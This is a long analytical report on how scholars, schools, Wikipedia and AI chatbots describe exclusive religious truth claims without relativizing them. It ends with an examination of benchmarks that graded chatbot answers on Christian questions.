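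### Smith's test

Wilfred Cantwell Smith thought exclusive belief was hard to reconcile with moral sensitivity, but he still proposed, in *Comparative Religion* (1959), that a statement about a living religion is valid only if that religion's believers can acknowledge it. Anything he wrote about Islam as a living faith, for example, was valid only insofar as Muslims could "say 'amen' to it."

Smith had practical reasons as well as philosophical ones. Western scholars had written about Buddhists and Muslims as if neither would read their work, but by the 1950s both were reading it. After *Time* published an article on Islam in 1951, more than one Muslim country temporarily banned the magazine. At McGill University in Montreal, where Smith taught, the Institute of Islamic Studies aimed for half its teachers and half its students to be Muslim.

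Smith limited the test in ways that summaries often omit. It covers what a religion means to the people who hold it, not external facts such as the date of a manuscript, which outsiders may discover and believers may refuse to accept. Believers can speak with authority only about the present, since religions change. Their approval is also not enough to make a statement true, because a writer can flatter them. Smith didn't think that scholars should simply repeat what believers say. He considered a book by Kenneth Cragg, a Christian, a better explanation of Islam for Christian readers than any modern Muslim had written.

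Smith added that a statement about a religion must also be acceptable to the outsider who makes it, or else it is insincere. Together with the requirement that believers accept the statement, this rules out "Muhammad is the final prophet," which a non-Muslim writer doesn't believe, and "Islam is one of many paths to God," which most Muslims would reject. "Sunni and Shia Muslims believe that Muhammad is the final prophet" meets both requirements.

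Smith also wanted scholars to construct accounts that made sense within two or more traditions at once, and he hoped for a religious history of humanity that members of every faith could recognize. Such accounts are easiest to write about prayer, pilgrimage and charity. Muslims and Bahá'ís disagree about who the final prophet was, so both could accept an account of that question only if it described their disagreement.

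### Misdescribing a belief and explaining it

Believers often accuse scholars of "reducing" religion to something else. In *Religious Experience* (1985), the American philosopher Wayne Proudfoot argued that this complaint confuses two practices. Descriptive reduction is failing to identify an experience, emotion or practice under "the description by which the subject identifies it" (quoted in Stepanenko, *The Fruits of the Unseen*, 2020). Explanatory reduction is explaining the experience in terms that the subject does not use and might reject. Proudfoot held that descriptive reduction is always a mistake and that explanatory reduction is a normal part of scholarship.

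Suppose a hiker at dusk runs from a log that he mistakes for a bear. "He was afraid of a log" misdescribes his fear, because he thought he was running from a bear. "He was afraid of a bear, because in the poor light a log looked like one" describes his fear correctly and then explains it in a way he would have disputed while running.

Proudfoot was writing about experiences, but the distinction also works for doctrines. The American sociologist Rodney Stark argued that exclusive loyalty helped Christianity to spread in the Roman Empire, since pagans divided their time and money among many gods while Christians gave everything to one church. Someone who knows his explanation could write about Peter's claim in several ways:

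| Sentence | Kind of reduction |
|---|---|
| "Early Christians preached that nobody could be saved through any other name." | None |
| "Early Christians preached that nobody could be saved through any other name, and the loyalty this demanded helped their churches to grow." | Explanatory |
| "Early Christians found in Jesus the path that was right for them." | Descriptive: they preached that it was the only one for anybody |
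| "When early Christians spoke of one saving name, they were expressing loyalty to their group." | Descriptive: the explanation has replaced the belief |

The problem with the last sentence is the hardest to notice because the sentence sounds like scholarship. Stark may be right about what the belief did for the churches, but Peter was talking about God and salvation.

The same distinction applies to two uses of Hick's theory. The statement "Christians believe that Jesus alone saves, and Hick explains this belief as one culture's response to the Real" is an explanatory reduction, which a Christian can dispute as a theory. The statement "Christianity teaches that it is one response to the Real" is a descriptive reduction, as is calling Christianity "one path among many" in a summary of Christian teaching.

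It isn't always obvious which description of a belief matches what the believer means. In *No Other Name?* (1985), the Catholic theologian Paul Knitter compared the New Testament's "one and only" language to a husband telling his wife that she is the most beautiful woman in the world. The husband is expressing love and hasn't compared her with every other woman. If the first Christians spoke this way, a literal reading misdescribes their belief. But in Acts 4:12, Peter is addressing a hostile court when he says that no other name can save people, and the language of love would be odd there. Whatever Peter meant, many Christians today cite the verse as a claim about everyone, so Knitter's reading would not describe what they believe.

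Some explanations of a belief conflict with it more than others do. Stark's explanation, that group loyalty helped Christianity spread, is compatible with Christianity, since God could have used that loyalty to spread the gospel. The psychologist William James mocked writers who dismissed Paul's vision as the result of a lesion in the brain of an epileptic. James thought the causes of an experience have no bearing on its value. Proudfoot answered that the experience includes a belief about its own cause. Paul believed he saw Jesus because Jesus was there, so if a lesion was the whole cause, Paul was mistaken. A scholar who offers such an explanation should admit that it contradicts Paul.

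The distinction appears in textbooks, as the critical article *Missing the Wood for the Trees* acknowledges, but it has opponents. Stepanenko, drawing on James, argues that an experience may have no single best description, which would leave the scholar with nothing definite to explain. One of James's correspondents, for example, reported feeling that something had entered his room at night and stayed for a minute or two. The difficulty is serious for an experience like this, but it matters less for a doctrine that a council has voted on and published.

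### Critics and caretakers

Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions at the University of Chicago, thinks that scholars have been far too polite. The fifth of the thirteen propositions in his *Theses on Method* (1996) begins, "Reverence is a religious, and not a scholarly virtue." Religious speakers claim an eternal and transcendent authority, but Lincoln holds that historians should study their speech as the work of particular people with particular interests. He would ask who is speaking, to what audience, what the speaker wants the audience to believe, and who gains or loses if they do.

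These questions are well suited to exclusive claims. When the Council of Florence condemned everyone outside the Church, the pope was trying to bring the Eastern churches under his authority, and a rival council in Basel was claiming to have deposed him. A historian who left that out would give an incomplete account, even though the bishops might have objected to its inclusion.

Lincoln's last thesis comes close to directly rejecting Smith's test. He writes that scholars who let the people they study define the terms in which those people will be understood have stopped working as scholars. They may have become advocates or friends, roles he considers respectable, or cheerleaders, which he considers less so. Russell McCutcheon of the University of Alabama argues similarly in *Critics Not Caretakers* (2001) that scholars of religion should not protect a tradition's image of itself. He thinks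 they should study how people use claims about the sacred to give ordinary human arrangements an authority that is hard to question.

Smith and Lincoln disagree less about description than it first appears. Smith gave believers authority over what their faith means to them, while Lincoln is mostly concerned with where a claim came from and what effects it has. A historian has to report the claim that only one church can save before asking who gains from it. Softening the claim would hide what Lincoln wants to examine. He also objects to relativism that protects other people's religions from questions scholars would readily ask about their own parents' religion. A writer who changes "Islam is true" to "Islam is true for Muslims" to be kind fails Smith's test, and Lincoln would call the change misplaced protection.

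They do differ over what a scholar should do next. A reader who asks only what the Catholic Church teaches about salvation doesn't much need to know about fifteenth-century church politics. Someone who asks why the Church came to teach it needs to ask Lincoln's questions, and an answer the pope would have approved might not explain it.

### Whose "amen" counts?

Smith's test is simple to apply only when believers agree. A Sunni will accept the sentence "Muslims hold that no prophet of any kind can come after Muhammad," but most Ahmadis, who also call themselves Muslims, will not. Hardly any statement about Islam would pass if every Muslim had to accept it, but requiring only a majority to accept it would leave Ahmadi beliefs out of the description.

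Lincoln warns that scholars tend to mistake the dominant part of a group for the whole without noticing. They do this, for example, when they define Hinduism by the texts of Brahmins, the priestly caste, or treat the statements of male elders as the religion of the Nuer, a people of South Sudan. They then repeat their informants' misrepresentations.

Church authorities and church members can also give different answers. In a Pew Forum survey published in 2008, 79% of American Catholics agreed that many religions can lead to eternal life. That view seems to conflict with *Dominus Iesus*, although a Catholic could think that Christ saves people through other religions. Still, a parishioner and a Vatican official might well want Catholicism summarized differently.

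Smith addressed the problem in a footnote, writing that a believer has final authority only for himself. That is reasonable, but it limits the test to statements about one Muslim rather than about Islam. His own essay shows that the result can depend on which believer is asked. As a Christian, Smith argued that exclusivism was not, or would not remain, an obligatory part of Christianity. Hendrik Kraemer, a Dutch missionary and former professor at Leiden, would not have accepted that statement. Smith disliked Kraemer's views, but he insisted on refuting them rather than excluding Kraemer from the discussion.

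A writer can avoid most of the difficulty by naming a smaller group. "The Catholic Church teaches," "most American Catholics told a survey" and "Ahmadis believe" each identify who could object to the description. Naming the group makes sentences longer and doesn't settle who is really a Muslim or a good Catholic, which is for Muslims and Catholics to argue about.

### Religions side by side

In *The Invention of World Religions* (2005), Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian at the University of Michigan, traces the history of the list of "world religions" to which scholars apply all these methods. She shows that well into the nineteenth century, European writers usually sorted humanity into Christians, Jews, Muslims and everyone else. By the early twentieth century they had a list of about ten world religions, each with its own name, history and teachings. At first the term implied a higher rank,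 and some scholars reserved it for religions that had spread beyond a single people and argued about whether Islam qualified. Masuzawa argues that with the later, more inclusive list, Europeans still claimed to speak for all humanity, but now in the language of pluralism.

Smith watched the list become standard in American universities. He records in his footnotes that Harvard named its new program "World Religions" in 1958, and that Chicago had just dropped its course on what scholars then called primitive religions. He approved of the attention to living faiths, but it meant that small ones were studied less.

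The list changes how an exclusive claim looks. A medieval Christian who divided the world into true believers and the rest was making a religious judgment. A textbook with a chapter for each religion reports that judgment as a fact about Christianity. This is fairer, and a textbook writer could hardly do otherwise. But a student may come to see religions as things of the same kind, each with a founder, a scripture and a set of holidays, and may find it strange that one of them should claim to be right. Masuzawa's history shows that people made the list and that it is not a neutral picture of how believers see their own religions. That doesn't make the list wrong, since a classification can be useful whatever its origins.

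In *God Is Not One* (2010), Stephen Prothero, who teaches religion at Boston University, calls the idea that all religions are different paths up the same mountain untrue and disrespectful. He thinks each religion starts from its own diagnosis of what is wrong with human life. For Christians, the problem is sin and the solution is salvation; for Muslims, pride and submission to God; for Buddhists, suffering and awakening. Asking which religion is best at providing salvation therefore favors Christianity, just as asking which sport is best at scoring runs favors baseball.

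Prothero's comparison of religions to different sports corrects the idea that all religions have the same goal, but it could wrongly suggest that they make no claims about outsiders. Basketball players don't think baseball players are mistaken, whereas Paul thought everyone had sinned, including people who had never heard of sin. Prothero also describes every religion under the same four headings: a problem, a solution, a technique for getting from one to the other, and exemplars who have done it. This scheme makes the differences easy to see, but it has no heading for what each religion teaches about the others.

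## What happened when schools and encyclopedias tried to be neutral about religion?

Schools and encyclopedias had to describe rival religions to a mixed audience long before chatbots did. Until the late 1960s, state schools in England taught Christianity in the hope that pupils would become or remain Christians. In 1971 the Schools Council, a government-funded body that developed new curricula, published *Working Paper 36*, a plan for secondary schools developed under Ninian Smart's direction. *Working Paper 36* equated the existing lessons with indoctrination. It proposed that pupils set aside their own beliefs while studying several religions with empathy.

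### British religious education

Local authorities soon began to rewrite their syllabuses. John Hick chaired the working party that coordinated Birmingham's new syllabus, which the city adopted in 1975. According to *The travail of multi-faith religious education in Britain* (Barnes, 2024), teachers typically organized lessons by theme, such as founders, scriptures, sacred buildings and festivals. A class could cover Easter, Eid and Diwali in one term without learning that Christians celebrate Easter because they believe Jesus rose from the dead, or that most Muslims deny he had died.

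L. Philip Barnes, of King's College London, has repeatedly criticized this approach. He argues that teachers officially set aside the question of whether religion is true while informally assuming that it is. He blames liberal Protestant theology, which treats religion as essentially an experience of the sacred and doctrines as later, inadequate attempts to describe it. On this view, two religions can contradict each other in doctrine and both be right about what matters. Teachers who absorbed this view could pass on something like Hick's theory without having read him.

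John Hull, an influential educator at Birmingham University, used the word "religionism" for the view that one religion is truer than others, and he thought this view encouraged intolerance. In *The Misrepresentation of Religion in Modern British (Religious) Education*, Barnes replies that most believers hold some such view, so lessons designed to discourage it misrepresent them for the sake of harmony. He also argues that such lessons are poorly suited to teaching respect for difference. If everyone belonged to one ethnic group, there would be no ethnic intolerance, but nobody would have learned to live with a neighbor who was different. In this report's terms, Hull tried to secure social pluralism by teaching religious pluralism, which social pluralism does not require.

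The evidence from classrooms is suggestive but mixed. Barnes cites *Does Religious Education Work?* (2013), a study by James Conroy and colleagues, which found that many teachers avoided comparing religions in the name of respect and that some gave bland accounts that believers would hardly have recognized. Pupils often got the impression that there was nothing to learn, since everyone was entitled to an opinion. Pupils in denominational schools were also more likely than those in mixed schools to report that their school had helped them get along with members of other religions, although the two kinds of school differ in many other ways. Barnes also cites a 2018 survey in which only 12% of pupils enjoyed the subject a lot, against 31% for history, but this measures the lessons' popularity rather than their accuracy. He acknowledges that many teachers lacked training in the subject, which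 could make their lessons vague under any theory of religious education.

Smart's defenders think Barnes has misread him. In *Secular Education and the Logic of Religion* (1968), Smart wrote that religious education should go beyond information to questions about the truth and worth of religion. It is unfair to blame him for lessons that never reached those questions, though this argument does less to defend the lessons themselves.

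Robert Jackson, of the University of Warwick, also thought that schools misrepresented religions, but he objected to textbooks that gave every religion a founder, a scripture and a doctrine of salvation, on the model of Christianity. In his "interpretive approach", pupils study how individual believers relate to their own community and to the wider tradition. This avoids presenting one official Islam, but Barnes asks whether "There is no God but Allah and Muhammad is his prophet" would count as the kind of fixed doctrine Jackson wants to avoid. Another critic, Andrew Wright, accused Jackson of treating religions as mere constructions. In *Contextual Religious Education and the Interpretive Approach*, Jackson answers that Wright quoted him selectively and exaggerated his position. Jackson's method allows a believer to tell the class that her religion is true for everyone, but there is a risk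 that pupils will hear this as a fact about her identity.

Since 1988, English law has required local religious education syllabuses to reflect the fact that Britain's religious traditions are mainly Christian, while taking account of the other principal religions. In 2018 a commission set up by the Religious Education Council proposed replacing religious education with "Religion and Worldviews", which would include secular outlooks such as humanism. Barnes opposed the plan, partly because it would leave less time for religions. Cooling (2021) replied in *The Commission on Religious Education* that Barnes had not justified his conclusion. Ministers did not adopt the plan. In November 2025 a government-commissioned review led by Becky Francis recommended adding religious education to the national curriculum, but only after religious and secular groups had worked out its content together.

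### Teaching about religion in American public schools

The First Amendment limits how American public schools can treat religion, because it bars the government from establishing one. In *Abington School Dist. v. Schempp* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states may not require schools to begin the day with Bible readings or the Lord's Prayer, even if they excuse children whose parents object. Critics feared that this would establish a "religion of secularism". Justice Tom Clark answered that the government may not show hostility to religion either. He added that schools may include the study of the Bible and comparative religion "when presented objectively as part of a secular program of education" (reprinted in Teaching American History, *Abington School District v. Schempp*).

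In 1988 seventeen religious and educational groups turned this distinction into practical advice, which appears in Freedom Forum's *Teaching About Religion*. They said schools should take an academic rather than devotional approach, and make students aware of religions without pressing them to accept any. Under these rules a teacher can report that Peter preached salvation only through the name of Jesus, but cannot tell the class either that Peter was right or that salvation comes through many names.

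The American Academy of Religion, the main association of scholars in the field, found that state standards already required a good deal of teaching about religion but that few teachers were trained to do it. Its 2010 guidelines explain the difference between devotional and academic study and give classroom examples. They rest on the premises that religions are internally diverse, change over time, and are embedded in culture. Religious Worlds of New York, a program for teachers, promotes the same premises. A teacher who starts from them is unlikely to tell students that Islam teaches that all non-Muslims go to hell. But a student who learns only how a doctrine varied and developed may conclude that people made it up. Historians can show that Muslims have interpreted the Qur'an in different ways, but this does not settle whether God revealed it.

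### The Hawkins County readers

In 1983 the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of reading textbooks from the publisher Holt, Rinehart and Winston. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade book and went on to spend more than 200 hours examining the series. She objected to passages on evolution, magic and pacifism, and to stories that in her view taught children that "all religions are merely different roads to God." Some schools let children use older textbooks in another room, until the school board voted unanimously to end the arrangement. Seven families sued. The trial judge ordered the schools to excuse their children from reading classes and awarded the parents more than $50,000.

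A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Chief Judge Lively (1987), in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, reasoned that a government burdens the free exercise of religion when it compels people to affirm or deny a belief, or to do something their religion forbids. The schools had only exposed students to other ideas. Students had to read and discuss the stories, but they were free to give a biblical interpretation.

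Lively also wrote that public schools may teach "a civil tolerance, not a religious one", meaning that people can live peacefully with those of other religions without accepting those religions as equal to their own. He added that the case would have been different if the schools had required children to believe, or to say they believed, that all religions are different roads to God. The school board agreed that it could not constitutionally do that. So the court and Frost agreed that "different roads to God" is a religious doctrine, but disagreed about whether the schools were imposing it.

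The court looked for lessons that required children to profess that any religion will do, but children can absorb that idea from a story without having to profess it. The parents objected, for example, to an excerpt from Anne Frank's diary in which Anne wants her friend Peter to have a religion but does not tell him it has to be Christianity.

Frost's testimony made it hard for the court to help her. She would accept lessons about other religions, but if they went into detail, she wanted teachers to say those religions were wrong, which public schools may not do. An expert witness for the parents suggested adding more material on Christianity and Judaism. Lively wrote that balance "lies in the eye of the beholder" and that followers of smaller religions might object to this addition.

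Judge Danny Boggs agreed with the result but not with the claim that reading is mere exposure. Until the 1960s the Catholic Church kept a list of books it considered a mortal sin to read, so a school that assigned one would have required a Catholic child to sin. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court moved closer to Boggs's view, siding with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority held that instruction can burden parents' religious freedom even if it doesn't force children to affirm anything. Courts must still consider whether a school presented the material neutrally.

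### Can neutral exposure weaken a faith?

The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg thought the judges in *Mozert* had failed to understand the parents' objection to neutrality. Judge Lively saw neutral exposure as the opposite of indoctrination, but Stolzenberg argued in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* (1993) that it can be a form of indoctrination. Children who compare many outlooks, without the teacher saying which is right, also learn that religions are things people choose between. The parents believed neutrality estranged children from their tradition "by turning religious absolutes into matters of personal opinion."

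Stolzenberg's argument applies to children who keep their parents' faith as well as those who lose it. A girl who once took it as fact that Jesus rose from the dead may come to think of this as something her family believes. She still accepts the doctrine, but as one contestable opinion among others. If Stolzenberg is right, years of careful attribution could relativize a religion even though every sentence was accurate. In the headline experiments by Chuey and his colleagues, the word "believe" made claims look more like opinion, which gives some reason to take this seriously.

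Stolzenberg called this effect plausible but did not show that it happens, and she discussed another scholar's evidence that schools have little influence on students' political values. A 2006 study by Emile Lester and Patrick Roberts offers a partial test. They surveyed students in Modesto, California, before and after a required ninth-grade course on world religions. After the course, students were more likely to think that the major religions share basic moral values, but no less likely to believe in the truth of their own. However, the course was short, and a student could still call her religion true while holding it in the more self-conscious way Stolzenberg described.

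Defenders of liberal education reply that future citizens need to know what other people think. In *Mozert*, Judge Cornelia Kennedy wrote that even if the reading textbooks burdened the families' religion, the state's interest in teaching children to think about controversial subjects would justify it. The philosopher John Rawls was more cautious in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought schools should teach children their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, and prepare them to cooperate fairly with other citizens. But he thought schools should not teach that a freely chosen way of life is better than an inherited one. Rawls admitted that even this limited education might draw some children away from their parents' beliefs, and thought society would have to accept this with regret.

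The political theorist Stephen Macedo applied Rawls's ideas to *Mozert* in a 1995 article. He argued that schools can teach that all religions are equal before the state without addressing whether they are equal before God. He accepted that this lesson would be harder on families like Frost's than on liberal ones, but did not think this entitled them to an exemption. *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community* (1997), which also supports liberal education, concedes more to Stolzenberg. It accepts that teaching by critical exposure indoctrinates students into a style of belief, and that no definition of "indoctrination" changes this.

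Rawls and Macedo give a good reason to make sure children learn about other views at some point in their schooling, but no reason to describe any one religion less precisely. A lesson on what Sunni Muslims believe can be entirely about Sunni Muslims if the class will study Hinduism next month.

### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's volunteer editors include believers and atheists who would each write a different article on Jesus. Its "neutral point of view" policy requires them to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Editors must not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, so they attribute these to the people who hold them. They also must not present facts as opinions, for example by writing that some people believe the Earth is round.

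Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public. On religion, the site's neutrality policy says articles should cover both what motivates believers and how their beliefs developed. If believers object to what historians have found, editors can report the objection but need not remove the findings. The policy illustrates this with an invented religion, Frisbeetarianism, in which some followers have changed their beliefs because of archaeology and others have not.

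The introduction to the English article on Jesus, as it stood in 2025, shows how these rules work. The editors first called him a first-century Jewish preacher and religious leader, a description that Christians, Muslims and atheists can all accept, though few Christians would put it first. Next they stated a sociological fact, that he is the central figure of the world's largest religion. They then attributed the theological claims to believers, writing that most Christians consider him the incarnation of God the Son and the awaited messiah. The word "most" is needed because some groups, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, don't believe he is God the Son.

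The editors then stated that nearly all modern scholars of antiquity agree that Jesus existed. In their account of his life, they stated as fact that the Romans crucified him, but wrote only that his followers became convinced of his resurrection. Both events are central to Christianity, but they needed different treatment because historians overwhelmingly accept the crucifixion and do not agree on the resurrection.

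Later sentences set out Christian beliefs about the virgin birth, atonement and resurrection, then the Muslim view that Jesus was a prophet but not divine, and the Jewish view that he was not the messiah. The editors did not try to harmonize these views, so a reader can see that they conflict. But the introduction left out the teaching that nobody is saved except through Jesus, so a reader could finish it without learning why Christians send missionaries.

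Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, complained in a 2020 essay that its article on Jesus was biased because it stated historians' doubts about the Gospels as fact, although a great many Christians disagree. By that standard, the editors could not have stated the crucifixion as fact either, because a great many Muslims disagree. They would have to attribute nearly every claim to someone, and readers could no longer tell which ones historians have good evidence for. Wikipedia's "due weight" policy, which gives views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources, avoids this problem. But editors then rely on academic sources to decide what counts as settled, and some believers do not accept the authority of those sources.

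### From a classroom to a chatbot

Like a careful teacher or a Wikipedia editor, a chatbot can attribute a doctrine to the people who hold it, report established history as history, and leave contradictions between religions visible. It can also apply Lively's distinction by encouraging a user to respect Hindus without implying that Hinduism and Islam are equally true.

The rules about balance are harder to apply to chatbots, because they depend on the audience. An encyclopedia article on Jesus has to serve everyone who looks him up, so it should include Christian, Muslim and Jewish views. Someone who asks a chatbot what Muslims believe about Jesus has already narrowed the subject, so the answer can leave out the Nicene Creed, and due weight applies only among Muslim views. The answer should give more space to the majority belief that God raised Jesus to heaven alive than to the Ahmadi belief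 that he survived the cross and died years later in Kashmir.

A school also balances its coverage of religions over years, and teachers know what their students have already covered. A chatbot often has no curriculum, and the user may never return, but that doesn't necessarily mean every answer should include every religion. The civic argument was about educating children whom the state requires to attend school. A chatbot's user may be an adult who has lived among other religions for decades, wants help with one verse, and can ask about other religions at any time.

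Chatbot users can stop reading, which the Hawkins County children could not do without leaving class and risking suspension. But chatbot users have less protection in other ways. Frost could read the whole series and take her objections to the principal, the school board and a judge. Wikipedia's readers can inspect an article's history and argue with its editors on a public page. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person in private, so a parent or an imam cannot check what it told everyone else. If it habitually turns "Islam is true" into "Islam is true for Muslims", individual users would struggle to notice the pattern.

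## What do AI models say when asked whether a religious claim is true?

A single user cannot tell whether a chatbot habitually softens religious claims, but researchers can test this by putting the same question to several chatbots. *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian* (Trepczyński, 2025) reports that in tests at the University of Warsaw in 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT and Gemini interpreted Bible passages correctly and had the core skills of a theologian. So leading models had already learned a good deal of Christian teaching, but this finding doesn't show how they answer when a user asks whether that teaching is true.

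A chatbot can answer "What do Christians believe about the resurrection?" without taking a position on it, but "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" is harder. The chatbot can answer yes or no, decline to answer, or report what various people think. A user who wanted one of these responses may be unhappy with the others.

### The 2025 AI Christian Benchmark

In 2025, The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical Protestants, published the *AI Christian Benchmark*, one of the first detailed records of how AI models answer questions about religious claims. Its researchers chose seven questions that people have often typed into Google. These asked who Jesus is, whether he really lived, whether he rose from the dead, whether God exists, why there is suffering, what the gospel is, and whether the Bible is reliable.

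The researchers put the questions to the free versions of seven popular AI platforms without further context, because they wanted the answers an ordinary user would get. Seven Christian scholars edited the scoring rubrics and graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more out of 100 meant an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of faith that Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants share. A score of 80 or more meant it also reflected historic Protestant creeds and the Gospel Coalition's statement of beliefs.

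Graham, in *AI Christian Benchmark*, a summary of the results, gave these overall scores:

| Platform | Score | Where its answers broadly led readers, according to the graders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | Toward Christian faith |
| Perplexity | 64 | Toward Christian faith |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 61 | "All sides" |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 59 | "All sides" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 52 | Away from Christian faith |
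| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 50 | Away from Christian faith |
| "Llama 3.7" (Meta) | 40 | Away from Christian faith |

No platform averaged 65, so even the two that supposedly led readers toward Christianity fell just short of the benchmark's mark for Nicene belief. The scores alone don't determine the three groups, since only three points separate Perplexity from Gemini. By June 2026 the groups had changed. Slides in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) describe two platforms that nudge users toward Christianity, two that nudge them away and three that give pluralist answers. The platform that moved was probably Claude, because The Gospel Coalition had already likened its answers to a less thorough version of Gemini's. If so, even the people who ran the test found it hard to distinguish an answer that leads away from Christianity from one that merely presents it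 alongside other views.

GPT-4o's reply to "Who is Jesus?" was typical of answers that present several views. It had separate headings for Christian, Islamic and historical perspectives, then short entries on Judaism and non-religious views. Gemini's answers sometimes also covered Bahá'í and Druze views.

GPT-4o presented these views without harmonizing them. Its reply states that Muslims reject the idea of Jesus as the Son of God and that most of them believe he was not crucified, but also that historians generally agree he was. A reader can easily see that these claims cannot all be true. However, the reply describes Jesus as "central to salvation in Christian belief", which is weaker than the teaching that nobody is saved without him. The introduction to Wikipedia's article on Jesus also left out this stronger claim.

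The platforms did best on "What is the gospel?", averaging 66, and averaged no more than 57 on any other question. "What is the gospel?" also asks most clearly what Christianity teaches, whereas "Does God exist?" doesn't mention Christianity. A Muslim, a Hindu or an atheist could ask whether God exists and might not want an answer based on the Nicene Creed. Some of the low scores may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the platforms.

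### Sorting the answers by their wording

Several phrases that The Gospel Coalition recorded use the relativizing devices described earlier, but others only look as if they do:

| Phrase | Platform and question | What the wording does |
|---|---|---|
| "For billions of Christians, he is the divine Son of God" | Gemini, "Who is Jesus?" | Uses "for", which could mean "according to" or "true for" |
| "a deeply personal and philosophical question" | Llama, "Does God exist?" | Makes a question about the universe sound like one about the user |
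| "largely depends on faith and individual interpretation" | Llama, "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" | Replaces the event with people's reasons for believing in it |
| "God's redemptive love through Christ" | Claude, "What is the gospel?" | Harmonizes, by choosing a theme that nearly all churches share |
| "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians" | Llama, "Was Jesus a real person?" | Presents a settled historical question as an open one |
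| "believed by Christians to be the Son of God" | GPT-4o and Claude, "Who is Jesus?" | Attributes the belief, without relativizing it |

The sentence after Gemini's phrase begins "For historians" and describes Jesus as a first-century Jewish preacher. Together, the two sentences suggest that Christians and historians see Jesus differently. But Christians also believe that he was a Jewish preacher, and being a historian does not require denying his divinity. Many historians are Christians. The disagreement is over whether that description is complete.

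Llama's phrase about ongoing debate over whether Jesus existed is a different kind of mistake, because nearly all scholars of antiquity agree that he did, and so do Muslims. An atheist historian would object to this answer as much as an evangelical would. It shows that a model that hedges on religious subjects can also hedge on ordinary facts about a religious figure.

The last phrase in the table is neutral, accurate about Christianity and close to Wikipedia's wording. The Gospel Coalition listed it among opening sentences that it considered suspiciously similar, and blamed the similarity on the companies' intervention in their models' answers.

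### Two answers about the resurrection

The Gospel Coalition opened its report by contrasting two answers to "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" DeepSeek's answer was that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars consider it "a highly probable event". Llama's answer was that there is "limited empirical evidence to support or refute the resurrection" and that belief in it depends largely on faith and on how people interpret religious texts.

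Neither model asserts in these passages that Jesus rose. DeepSeek attributes the belief to Christians, then describes the scholarship in a way that favors it, mentioning the scholars who find the resurrection probable and leaving out those who don't. Many historians would accept Llama's first claim. So DeepSeek's answer isn't obviously more accurate than Llama's on the historical question, although the graders scored DeepSeek well above every other platform here.

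Only Llama's second claim treats the truth of the resurrection as relative. It may just mean that people who believe in the resurrection usually do so because of their faith, which is a reasonable sociological claim. But the user asked whether a man came back to life, and someone who is told that this depends on individual interpretation could easily conclude that there is no fact of the matter. Paul may have been mistaken, but in 1 Corinthians 15 he presents the resurrection as an event with witnesses, not as a personal interpretation. He lists people he says saw the risen Jesus, including more than five hundred at one time, and adds that most of those five hundred are still alive.

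Llama could have stayed skeptical and avoided this problem by answering that Christians believe Jesus physically rose, that historians disagree about what happened, and that the evidence cannot settle the question to everyone's satisfaction. The graders would probably still have scored that answer badly, even though it would have described Christian belief accurately and given an atheist no reason to object.

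### What a low score can mean

The graders included professors at Covenant College, Reformed Theological Seminary and Biola University's Talbot School of Theology, all evangelical institutions. This affects the highest scores most. A careful Catholic account of the gospel that gives baptism and the Eucharist a large role could fully agree with the Nicene Creed and still score below 80, because an 80 requires agreement with Protestant creeds.

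The Gospel Coalition acknowledged that it had hurried to publish, tested only seven questions and kept the sample small enough to grade by hand. The choice of questions made a large difference. DeepSeek would have averaged 69 without "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?", which implies that it averaged only about 50 on those two. That gap of nearly 20 points is wider than the gap between DeepSeek and Claude, so seven different questions might have put another model first.

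The scores also measure default behavior more than knowledge. According to The Gospel Coalition, every platform can give a perfect answer if the user asks for one consistent with the Nicene Creed.

The biggest difficulty is that a single score covers two different faults. On suffering, Llama mixed Christian arguments with ideas about karma, which could confuse readers about what Christians think. GPT-4o usually gave a brief answer that fitted the Nicene Creed, but surrounded it with longer answers from other traditions and warnings that the question was controversial. Both models lost points, but Llama's mixing is an error on any view, while GPT-4o's additions are a fault only if the user wanted to know about Christianity alone.

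TrueCatholic AI (2026), a company that sells a Catholic chatbot, put 50 questions to five leading models and had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The company then deducted points for "neutrality violations", which it defines as cases where a model treats defined Catholic dogma as merely one opinion among many. Treating dogma this way is very close to relativizing it.

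| Model | Score before deductions | Violations | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.69 | 22 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.67 | 28 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.60 | 25 | 2.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.64 | 28 | 2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.98 | 39 | 1.62 |

Before deductions, the first four models scored within a tenth of a point of one another. Nearly all the difference between their final scores comes from how they framed Catholic dogma. The company wrote of GPT-4o, "Knows the faith, treats it as opinion".

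TrueCatholic AI has an interest in these results. It openly says that it designed the test, and its own product got a perfect 5.00. The product runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a written charter added, and the same model scored 2.56 without the company's additions. Even if the judge favored the product, this gap suggests that the model did not lack knowledge of Catholicism. The deductions are also fair only where a question asked what the Church teaches. If a user asks whether Mary was really taken up into heaven, a chatbot that reports disagreement among Christians is giving an accurate answer.

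### The 2026 edition

The benchmark's second edition appeared in October 2026 and covered 46 models. In the French version, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) write that models still default to pluralism when asked basic questions of theology and ethics, and that this is unhelpful. By "pluralism" they mean roughly the habit of presenting all sides, not Hick's theory.

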